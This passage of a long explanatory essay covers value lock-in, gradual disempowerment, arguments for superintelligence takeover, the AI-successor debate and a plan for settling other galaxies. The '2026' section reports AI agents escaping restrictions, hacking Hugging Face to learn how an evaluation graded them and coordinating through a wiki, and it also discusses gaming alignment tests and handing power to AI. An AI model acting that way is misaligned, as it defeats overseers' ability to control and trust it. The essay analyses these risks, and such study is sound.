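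The founders would therefore have to choose how much discovery to give up for stability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, and those about carrying out intentions somewhat less certain. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could accept complete stagnation. Leaving aliens aside, they also think a society could more likely than not remain stable for a trillion years. The least secure part of the argument is that a society could do so while continuing to learn.

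### Rebels and rivals

An institution with loyal machines would no longer depend on people's obedience. A general strike could not stop it, because machines would do all the essential work. It would only have to prevent active attacks, and in principle it could assign an AI system to watch every person on Earth.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives enough figures to estimate the cost of using machines to watch everyone on Earth. In 2022, eight graphics chips could be rented for about $10 an hour, and together they probably matched or exceeded a human brain in raw computing speed. Renting that much computing power for each of eight billion people would cost around $700 trillion a year, or six times what the world economy produces. But computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every decade. After a 300-fold fall, total surveillance would cost about 2% of today's world output.

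Much less would probably be enough. The institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for parts of space that it didn't control. People could otherwise say and do what they liked, and could even change the system by voting if the constitution allowed it.

Rival states are a bigger problem. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now known as Coefficient Giving, argued on his blog Cold Takes that a nation of digital people could be much more stable than any human one. The economist Robin Hanson objected that competition between societies would keep the world changing. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, agreed that this is the source of instability that technology seems least likely to remove, and described lock-in as one of the less developed parts of his case. He suggested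 three ways in which competition might still end:

- The first country to automate research, even by a few months, could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead and take control.
- The major powers could foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy.
- Settlements in space could turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever made the early claims would keep them.

Karnofsky also pointed out that unending competition might have a predictable result. If societies could control everything except one another, the most aggressive and hard-working kinds of digital being might spread through most of the galaxy. This would be lock-in by the definition above, because the range of possible futures would have narrowed even though nobody had chosen those values. The future would stay open only if neither a ruler nor competition settled it, and Karnofsky thought that might require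 deliberate protection.

He also argued that the risk of lock-in accumulates over time, because a society that rejects it can still choose it later but may never be able to reverse that choice. If the chance of entering a permanent state were 0.1% each year, there would be a 63% chance of it happening within 1,000 years, and it would be almost certain within 10,000. This depends on the yearly chance staying above zero. A society could try to lower it by making lock-in very hard, but that is also a lasting commitment.

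Hanson returned to the subject a year later in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book. He doubts that any one power will pull far enough ahead to take over the world. Even if one did, he argues, it would meet competing alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its values would not be locked in forever. MacAskill and Finnveden accept the point about aliens, but a billion years is still about 200,000 times as long as people have had writing.

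### Immortal rulers and made-to-order successors

MacAskill describes several other ways to fix values, some of which need no constitution. The simplest is for a ruler not to die. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar but less extreme effect.

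Hanson replies that those who live a long time need not keep the same values. Firms, cities and nations can last for centuries, and their values often change greatly. People change their minds within a lifetime, and if Stalin had lived for a thousand years, he might have come to want things that would have astonished his younger self.

But a ruler who feared this could alter his own mind to prevent it. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, first as digital minds and perhaps later as biological ones. A religious zealot could make himself completely certain of his faith. By the rules of probability, no evidence can change a belief held with a probability of exactly 1. Milder changes could last too, if they included a wish to keep them. Social pressure might also lead ordinary people to alter their minds, to prove their loyalty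 to a party or their disgust at some opinion.

Values could also last if each generation designed the next. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose the systems' values. A dictator with that power could design a population that sincerely approved of him, so he would need no secret police. The danger is subtler in democracies. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances partly because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works in this way, parents and companies could unintentionally stop it by building their own morals into every new mind.

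Technological maturity, if it ever arrives, would remove another cause of change, since no new invention could upset the existing order as the printing press did. It would also fix the balance between attack and defence. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until somebody invented a way past them, and at maturity there would be no more such inventions. If defence were then stronger, borders might stay where they were indefinitely.

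Hanson doubts that large structures can last that long, even if nobody attacks them. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that complex organisations and software "consistently rot", and that a world government strong enough to suppress competition would slowly decay and drag civilisation down with it. A reader commenting on Paul Christiano's essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition* argues that European standards of reasoning spread largely because other societies had to compete with Europe, and that without such pressure a society's standards can slide back or drift at random.

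Karnofsky answers that digital people could use error correction, living in a virtual world that reset itself whenever some key feature changed. That would avoid much of what programmers call rot, which happens because engineers keep modifying a program and the hardware and other software around it keep changing. There would be little reason for either in a world that stood still. Hanson's objection is therefore weak if a civilisation is stagnant, but much stronger if it keeps growing, spreading and inventing.

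### A third of the uncertainty in one century

A regime could stay in power for millions of years without planning that far ahead from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years. It uses those years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years. If the regime has a 99% chance of surviving each period, it has an 84% chance of surviving them all. At 90% per period, that chance falls to 17%. Both figures assume that the yearly risk of collapse halves every time the period doubles. If the risk stayed at even 0.1% a year, the regime would very probably be gone within 5,000 years. The idea therefore depends on rulers becoming more secure about as fast as they extend their plans, which no historical regime has managed for long.

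MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. If the future will turn out either excellent or worthless, the variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the chance of the excellent outcome. At even odds, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, and a fall of a third brings it to about 0.167, which is 0.79 × 0.21. By his estimate, this century's events might therefore move the odds from 50–50 to roughly 79–21, in either direction. He attributes most of the fall in variance to causes other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from people.

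The estimate is MacAskill's own judgement, which he supports in several steps. When he wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. He thinks explosive growth in technology and industry would more likely than not follow, and would probably leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest. People with power have usually tried to keep it, and the leaders of that country or alliance would have strong reasons to do so, if only to survive a dangerous period. Longer lives would also give them more to gain from staying in power.

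His historical examples leave little doubt that people have wanted to fix a society's values, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could succeed. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished by 1350. But England's Mary I burned Protestants, her successor Elizabeth I executed Catholics, and both groups still exist there. His conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that AGI would change what is possible. "About a third" seems a reasonable guess for someone who accepts that claim, but a tenth or a half would be just as hard to refute.

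### Permanent rules and temporary ones

It would be good for some commitments to last. People might want to guarantee basic human rights forever, or to ban weapons that could end civilisation if used once. A durable agreement could also prevent wars. Two countries may both prefer a compromise to fighting and still fight, because neither trusts the other to keep its word after the balance of power shifts. If they jointly built AI systems to enforce the compromise, they would no longer need to trust each other to keep it.

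*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people approve of, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill makes a similar proposal in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin. He opposes fixing today's best guess about the ideal society, because it surely contains errors that nobody can see yet. He would rather secure a process for working out what that society would be, as the American Constitutional Convention did when it set up a system that left room for experiment.

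Hanson sees a danger in this. A central power strong enough to protect a long period of reflection is also strong enough to end it, and he thinks it would make values converge faster than competition would. In his book, MacAskill acknowledges part of the problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox. To prevent bad values from becoming permanent, people have to make some institutions permanent. He would reduce the danger by having several democratic countries develop superintelligence and write its constitution together. Any one of them might turn authoritarian, but probably not all. If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that all five would is only 0.03%. As with the ten copies, though, a shared cause could make that figure far too low, because the technology that tempts one government will also be available to the others.

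In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill also proposes that any major new law or institution should expire after a fixed period unless people vote to renew it. Thomas Jefferson wanted this for every law and constitution, with a limit of 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, shows that it can work. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms made it easier for countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill thinks the approach suits questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as which rights AI systems should have and who may use the resources of space.

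It is not obvious how to measure the period before a law expires. If machines think a hundred times faster than people, a 20-year law lasts for 2,000 years of their thinking. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. But if computing grew tenfold a year, a law set to expire after ten times the computation of its first year would lapse in just under two years, perhaps before a human parliament had finished reviewing it. A sensible expiry clause might need to set limits in both years and computation.

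Formation Research, an organisation that studies the risks of lock-in, proposes building the time limit into the machines. An AI system with great power could restart at regular intervals, or stop working after a certain age. The proposal is meant for AI of roughly human ability, since a more capable system might remove the limit. Restarts could also help to preserve an AI's values, as in MacAskill's scenario, where the dominant power reloads the original AGI to stop its values from changing. A restart reduces the machine's control only if somebody else can decide what happens while it is switched off.

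## Gradual disempowerment and takeover: what losing control would mean

If machines enforce a constitution, people at least decide what it says at the start. People could also lose that power altogether through disempowerment, the loss of their ability, as a group, to decide what happens to them and their civilisation. This could happen slowly, as companies and governments hand one task after another to obedient machines, or quickly, if AI systems with goals of their own seized power.

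### Losing influence without a rebellion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control gradually even if no machine disobeys. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and his co-authors think it matters more that these systems cannot run without human work and thought. This protection is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

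In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and workers' pay has made up around 60% for over a century. Most people can buy things because somebody pays them to work. Machines that did every job better and more cheaply would end those wages. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster rivals, and students would have little reason to train for jobs that machines were about to take. People might see little warning in their wages. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks.

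People could stay rich for a long time while deciding less and less, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't get what they need. An invented example shows how the first can lead to the second. Suppose total output grows by 30% a year and people's income by 5%. After 20 years people are 2.7 times as rich as before, but their share of output has fallen to 1.4% of what it was. If the price of land has risen as fast as total output, it is 190 times higher, and a year's income buys only 1.4% as much land. Growing food takes land, so people might struggle to afford food even if films and conversation cost almost nothing.

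Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. States that live off oil or other natural wealth depend less on their citizens, and their rulers tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. It could also use AI to replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. Elections might continue, but ministers would rely on AI systems to draft new laws and explain the existing ones.

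Culture has had some protection from harmful beliefs because beliefs spread from person to person, and one that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and increasingly read most of what circulates, a harmful ideology could spread without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, later models trained on the posts, and a model from a different company could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because Sydney did little harm and people still write for other people.

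Governments may fail to restrain companies, and voters may fail to restrain governments, because those with power in one area can use it to gain power in another, whatever their goals. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence laws and attitudes. A remedy in one area can also shift the problem to another. Suppose machines take most of the jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. That prevents poverty, but citizens then rely for their income on a state that hardly needs them. If they later want protection from AI propaganda, they have to let the same state decide what people may publish.

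### Pensioners, shareholders and protesters

Pensioners don't fit this theory well. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. So people can keep their influence when the state needs their labour less. But neither example shows what would happen if nobody's work mattered. Pensioners vote in countries that can't run without workers, and most of those workers expect to grow old themselves. Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and its army.

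People could also live on what they own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect machines to take over much human work without overturning the existing economic order. Even supporters who expect almost complete automation think people will still take part as owners and consumers. Kulveit and colleagues answer with the researcher Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who were in a very strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed rich, so the example is better evidence of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment. But property is worth something only while courts and police protect it, so shareholders would still depend on the state.

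Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe and nobody organises against it. But people act on what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could likewise cause mass protests, bans or violent conflict before machines could do most jobs. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

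Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. Their main worry is that a country that limited AI to keep its people in charge might fall behind countries that did not, and the strongest economies would then be the ones whose citizens had the least say. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline much less likely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win or that it would come in time. If wages held up until late in the process, workers would have little reason to strike while a strike could still be effective.

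### The argument that a superintelligence would take over

The best-known case for a sudden loss of control comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of the dangers of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets out the premises, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, and Nate Soares, who leads it, defend the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. With the main reason for each premise, the argument goes like this:

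1. AI will not stop at human ability. The program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the board game Go and became stronger than any human player in three days.
2. A superintelligence will very likely behave as if it had goals. Developers train AI to complete long tasks, and a system can't do that unless it finds ways round obstacles. This doesn't require feelings. A chess program will defend its queen without caring about anything.
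3. It will very likely have the wrong goals. Training adjusts a system until its behaviour scores well, but many different goals would produce that behaviour during training. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people invented contraception.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and people might switch the system off or build a rival. So it would have a reason to remove them, and it would be able to. People might also die as a side effect, for example if its fast-growing industry overheated the planet.

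MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how the machine would win. Similarly, someone playing a far stronger chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

Because the conclusion needs all four premises, moderate doubts about each add up. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. At 60% each, it is about 13%. Researchers who accept the general argument can therefore give very different odds. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Franzen worries more about people using AI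 to oppress and kill other people.

### What happened in 2026

A year earlier, Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most existing models were pretty well aligned, meaning that they mostly tried to do what they should. But he was very worried about future models.

The following summer, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their restrictions at OpenAI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that hundreds of agents gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Some agents broke their restrictions by communicating through an old wiki, and others attacked a software repository. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, add that agents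 had begun to escape their restrictions inside OpenAI in May, and that the company did not disclose the hacking until the end of July.

These incidents are good evidence for premise 2, since the agents worked together to overcome one obstacle after another for the sake of a score. They also support part of premise 3, because nobody at OpenAI intended them. They are much weaker evidence for premise 4, because the agents were trying to get better grades, and people eventually found out and stopped them.

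Some researchers think the danger may come from models that nearly always behave well. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), Rohan Subramani suggests that the chance of an existential catastrophe could exceed 10% even if AI systems did roughly what people intended on the vast majority of tasks. This is easier to believe given the scale of use. If AI systems did a billion tasks a day and one in a million went badly wrong, there would be 1,000 such failures daily. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also took part in the discussion, still expects most of the risk to come from systems whose goals are consistently wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo asks whether human slaves would also count as "mostly aligned". Slaves mostly did what their owners intended, but that was no evidence that they shared their owners' aims.

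Developers have begun to publish arguments that their own models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have overlooked severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. If Anthropic had overlooked such a model, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent catastrophic harm.

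Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the testing organisation METR, reviewed this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

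A model that is safe because it is not very capable becomes less safe as it improves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Better tests might show whether alignment is keeping pace with capability, but they don't exist yet. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned in training to pass such tests.

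### Would the fastest learner win?

A superintelligence with the wrong goals would still need enough power to carry them out. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that the first country or company with sufficiently advanced AI will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", because AI will speed up AI research and the leader's advantage will keep growing. If the AI had escaped its owner's control, it would hold that advantage instead of its owner.

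Whether a lead grows depends on how capability grows. Suppose one AI project is six months behind another. If the capability of each doubles every two years, the leader stays about 1.2 times as capable. If the doubling time halves with each doubling, as in Ray Solomonoff's example, the leader is 1.25 times as capable after two years and six times as capable after 3.9 years. The argument for decisive power therefore depends on a software feedback loop that keeps accelerating, and there is still little evidence for one.

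A large lead in research would also have to become a lead in physical power, which takes factories, trials and time. A country with nuclear weapons could deter a cleverer opponent unless the opponent found a way to stop the missiles or disable them before launch. Supporters of the dominance view expect AI to make both possible. But gradual disempowerment could make a sudden takeover much easier, because AI might not need new weapons if governments had already put it in charge of the existing ones.

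Competition among AI systems might also keep any one of them from taking control, much as rival states restrain one another. But the agents at OpenAI coordinated with each other against the rules, which is a reason not to rely on such competition. Even if AI systems did compete, people might gain little, just as small countries do not always benefit when great powers fight, and competition is the main force behind gradual disempowerment.

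Robin Hanson has long argued that shared law would protect people better than shared values. AI systems that needed property rights to deal peacefully with one another would have a reason to keep the laws that also protect human owners. This protection holds as long as the law covers everyone. European settlers in America, for example, had well-developed property law among themselves but still took land from the people who already lived there.

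Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt the whole scenario of a superintelligence escaping human control. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which spread through the economy over decades because organisations needed time to change. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, and recommend methods that engineers already use for other risky systems, such as monitoring a program and giving it only the access it needs. Their view explains why a clever model can have little effect for years. But the protections they recommend must now withstand systems that are good at breaking into computers. Yudkowsky and his co-authors note that by March 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state.

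Gradual disempowerment needs fewer unusual assumptions than a takeover. It requires machines that do most work better than people, and competition strong enough to make owners use them. A takeover also requires the machines to have wrong goals that nobody corrects and a decisive advantage over people. But a takeover would leave far less time to react, so it could justify as much concern even if it were less likely.

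### Control over AI and control over what people care about

Most writers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer restrain an AI system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think this misses what people want from control. They define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly reach, and then reach them reliably. A farmer who controls his fields well and has an excellent harvest will still go hungry if he can't cook. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, do not count.

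By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If thousands of people ask AI systems to produce fake evidence and the systems comply, each user fully controls the system they use, but judges can no longer reliably find out what happened. Gradual disempowerment is the same problem on the scale of a civilisation. Every AI system may do exactly what its owner asks while people lose control over wages, laws and culture.

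Conversely, people might give up direct control over a superintelligence but keep control over what they care about, provided that it reliably did what they wanted and let them change their minds. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, has no control over the surgeon but still gets the operation he chose. The last condition matters because Chin and colleagues count the ability to reset goals as part of control. By that standard, a patient who could never wake up and refuse further treatment would not be in control, even if every operation went well.

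Control also depends on who has it and over what. When a company replaces its staff with AI, its owners may gain control over the business while the staff lose control over their working lives. Humanity as a whole also has some control to lose, although some people say it never had any. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Humanity's control has been weak and occasional, but it could become much weaker.

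### Four ways it could end

Extinction is the only outcome that is certain to be permanent. It would take everything from the people who died and prevent all later human lives.

People might instead survive without power. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to cattle on an industrial farm, which live in a system they neither understand nor influence. Farmers have a reason to keep cattle alive, but an AI civilisation might have no use for people. It might provide them with food and shelter only while doing so took few resources, and they could do nothing if that changed.

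In comfortable dependence, people are healthy, rich and well entertained, and machines make the decisions that matter. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, uses the word "disenfranchisement" for cases in which AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future. How bad this would be is debatable. Most people today have no say in who controls nuclear weapons, yet many live good lives. The loss might be hard for an individual to notice. Kulveit and colleagues nonetheless call this outcome an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer put the world's resources to uses of their own choosing. The risk would also never end, since everyone's comfort would depend on the machines continuing to provide it.

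Losing control would matter far less for the long run if people later regained it, however terrible it was at the time. Japan lost its sovereignty in 1945 and recovered it in 1952, but its occupiers wanted to go home, whereas an AI system that had seized power might never give it up. People would be more likely to recover from gradual disempowerment than from a takeover, provided they acted while they could still run farms, power stations and courts without the machines. Once nobody had those skills, switching the machines off might kill more people than leaving them on.

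### What would come after people

If humans went extinct, another civilisation might take their place. In his Forethought essay on lasting change, MacAskill estimates that if most other mammals survived, there would be a better than even chance of another species developing a technological civilisation before Earth became uninhabitable. Even if none did, he gives around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

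If both chances are exactly 50%, something fills the gap with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Give a lasting human civilisation a worth of 1 and its replacement a worth of *r*. The long-run gain from preventing extinction is then

$$1-0.75\,r$$

If the replacement is exactly as good as humanity (*r* = 1), the gain is 0.25, which is 75% less than if nothing ever replaced humanity. If the replacement is more than a third better, the gain is negative. The formula leaves out the deaths of everyone alive, which would be a catastrophe whatever came afterwards. The two probabilities are little more than guesses, because nobody has seen a technological civilisation evolve a second time or seen any aliens.

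An AI takeover is different because another civilisation would probably replace ours at once. A system that had seized power would very likely go on to build a growing AI civilisation, so the long-run gain from preventing a takeover is close to 1 − *r*. As MacAskill points out, anyone who calls a takeover bad for the long-term future must therefore believe that the AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one, not just that a civilisation is better than none. He suspects that most readers do think it would be worth less. But he sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to judge, say, whether American or Chinese dominance would be better in the long term.

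Together, two considerations make it reasonable to bet that *r* is below 1, though neither proves it. First, a civilisation of AI systems might contain no conscious beings, and nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious. Nick Bostrom has called a technologically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious a "Disneyland with no children", and such a society might have no value at all. Second, an AI system that took over by killing or subjugating the people who made it would have shown how it treats others when they are in its way, so its civilisation would probably be worse than one built by AI systems in general.

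### The debate about AI successors

Some people would not regard the end of human rule as a loss. Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems through reward), explained why in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He begins by arguing that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation represents humanity as a whole, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
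2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

So power will pass to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced. Patel accepts all four steps. The fourth is less certain than it looks, because the most intelligent people rarely run countries. It is more convincing between species, since chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to them. But even if succession is certain in the long run, it could take ten years or ten thousand, and its terms could vary widely.

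Sutton also thinks people should feel positive about it. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building a mind would be a great success in that effort. He describes it as a new stage in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and improve their own design. He argues that people can choose to see such minds as their offspring and take pride in them, and that human history gives little reason to think people should stay in charge forever. He calls the present state of the world "pretty bad" and warns people against feeling entitled to the future because they got here first.

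His view is stronger than it may sound. Everyone alive today will die and leave the world to others, whose values may be as strange to us as ours would be to a medieval peasant. If AI systems were conscious, kinder than people and wiser, it would be hard to justify keeping power in human hands just because we are human.

Patel replies that kinship is not what matters. People would not want to hand the future to a generation of Nazis just because the Nazis were human. He adds that a bad situation does not justify every change, since a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar still had reason to ask what the Bolsheviks planned to do. Patel compares AI to children. Good parents teach their son to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but they do not decide that he will be president. When Sutton asks whether there are any universal values, Patel says that he doesn't think so, but that people can still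 give their children a good education.

The comparison with children supports Patel more than Sutton. Children spend years depending on their parents, who can watch how they turn out, and they rarely take over by force. People can also object to being killed without any sense of entitlement. The AI systems of 2026 are not the designed minds that Sutton celebrates, because their developers train them without fully understanding what goes on inside. His case is a good reason not to insist that people must rule forever, but it gives little support for handing power soon to systems whose goals nobody can check.

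Sutton says that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. A takeover would fail that condition. Gradual disempowerment is a harder case, since people might freely choose each step without ever choosing the result. It is also unclear who could agree to a succession on humanity's behalf if, as Sutton claims in the first step of his argument, nobody represents it.

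## Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for settling the reachable universe

Nearly all the matter and energy that civilisation could ever use lies outside the solar system, whether people or machines end up in charge. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out how a civilisation with a single star could send machines to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no aliens, by showing that it applies to other galaxies as well as our own.

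They do not predict that anyone will do this. They ask what known physics allows, on the assumption that people will eventually copy anything nature does and automate any task they can do themselves. The plan goes like this:

1. Land an automated mine and one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. Turn the planet into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.
3. Use their power to launch at least two probes at every reachable galaxy.
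4. Each probe coasts for up to billions of years, brakes with a rocket and lands on an asteroid or planet.
5. There it copies itself, builds another swarm of collectors and sends probes to the other stars in that galaxy.

The probes fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from one galaxy to the next, so two or three generations of them could reach nearly every star.

### Taking Mercury apart

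Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of panels receives 9 gigawatts. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this becomes useful energy and that a tenth of the useful energy lifts material off the planet. Lifting a kilogram takes about 9 megajoules, so this energy lifts roughly a million tonnes a year. If half of that material becomes collectors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre, one year of mining yields about 130 square kilometres of collectors. The collectors take five years to make and put into orbit, and then they power more mining.

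With this feedback, Mercury is dismantled in 31 years, most of it in the last four. Growing from one square kilometre to a complete shell takes 55 doublings, or one about every seven months. That rate is close to the best case for a robot economy on Earth. Energy is not an obstacle, because in about 80 minutes the Sun gives off enough to overcome Mercury's gravity. It is less clear how to cool the planet's hot core while machines dig it up.

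The finished swarm would need constant steering. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this a minor difficulty, since the collectors have plenty of energy for course corrections. But according to *Ground to Dust* (2025), collisions would destroy a full swarm with randomly scattered orbits in about one orbital period. *Dust to Dust* (2026) describes how fragments from each collision smash more collectors until only dust remains. The destruction starts once the collectors' orbits begin to cross, so the machines in charge could never stop steering for long.

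### Why six hours

The replicator, the part of the probe that has to arrive, weighs 30 grams in the main version of the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg compare it to an acorn, which can weigh one gram and grows into a large tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. Data would add little weight, since one gram of storage as dense as DNA could hold the connections of about a million human brains. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit is a 500-tonne replicator that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 with very cautious assumptions.

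Nearly all the launch mass is fuel for braking. For a speed *v*, a rocket with exhaust speed *u* needs a starting mass $m_0$ for each unit of mass $m_1$ that arrives:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}=\exp\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(v/c)}{u/c}\right)$$

Armstrong and Sandberg put the exhaust speed of a fusion rocket at 8.4% of the speed of light, *c*. To stop from 80% of light speed, the rocket must start with about 450,000 times the mass of its payload. A 30-gram payload therefore needs a starting mass of 13.6 tonnes, which they round up to 15 tonnes.

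| Braking rocket | Speed | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of *c* | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% of *c* | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% of *c* | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| None | 99% of *c* | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

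The probe without a rocket relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it down, which works only for the most distant galaxies. The title comes from the fusion probe, the most expensive of the four:

1. At 80% of light speed, a probe's kinetic energy is two-thirds of $mc^2$. For 15,000 kilograms that is $9\times10^{20}$ joules.
2. Two probes for each of 762 million galaxies makes 1.52 billion probes, which need $1.37\times10^{30}$ joules.
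3. The Sun emits $3.8\times10^{26}$ watts. The swarm delivers a third of that and the launchers pass on half, which leaves $6.3\times10^{25}$ watts.
4. Dividing the energy by the power gives about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

A civilisation could collect the energy for the launch in six hours at full power, or in 250 days using a thousandth of its power. With 500-tonne replicators, the same launch would take 11,400 years at full power, which is still short compared with the journey.

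### What nobody has tested

| Step | Known physics | Untested engineering | Work for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Mercury | Sunlight supplies enough energy | Factories that build more factories from rock | Running the mines without people |
| Run the swarm | Collectors can orbit the Sun | Steering a whole shell of them | Preventing collisions without a break |
| Launch | Electric power can accelerate a probe | Launchers for speeds near that of light | Aiming at over 100 million galaxies |
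| Cross space | A coasting probe needs no fuel | Surviving dust, and working after billions of years | Repairing damage |
| Brake | The rocket equation | Nearly perfect nuclear or antimatter rockets | Choosing where to land |
| Copy itself | Living things already do it | A 30-gram machine that can start an industry | Everything, with no help from home |

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. Because the rocket equation is exponential, a small loss of efficiency greatly increases the probe's mass. They assume that a fission rocket can use 90% of the energy that fission releases, and suggest that current reactor designs could exceed 50%. At 50%, the 35-tonne probe grows to about 3,500 tonnes. Collecting the energy for the launch would then take a little over two days instead of half an hour. The energy requirement would still be manageable,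 but the rocket would be much harder to build.

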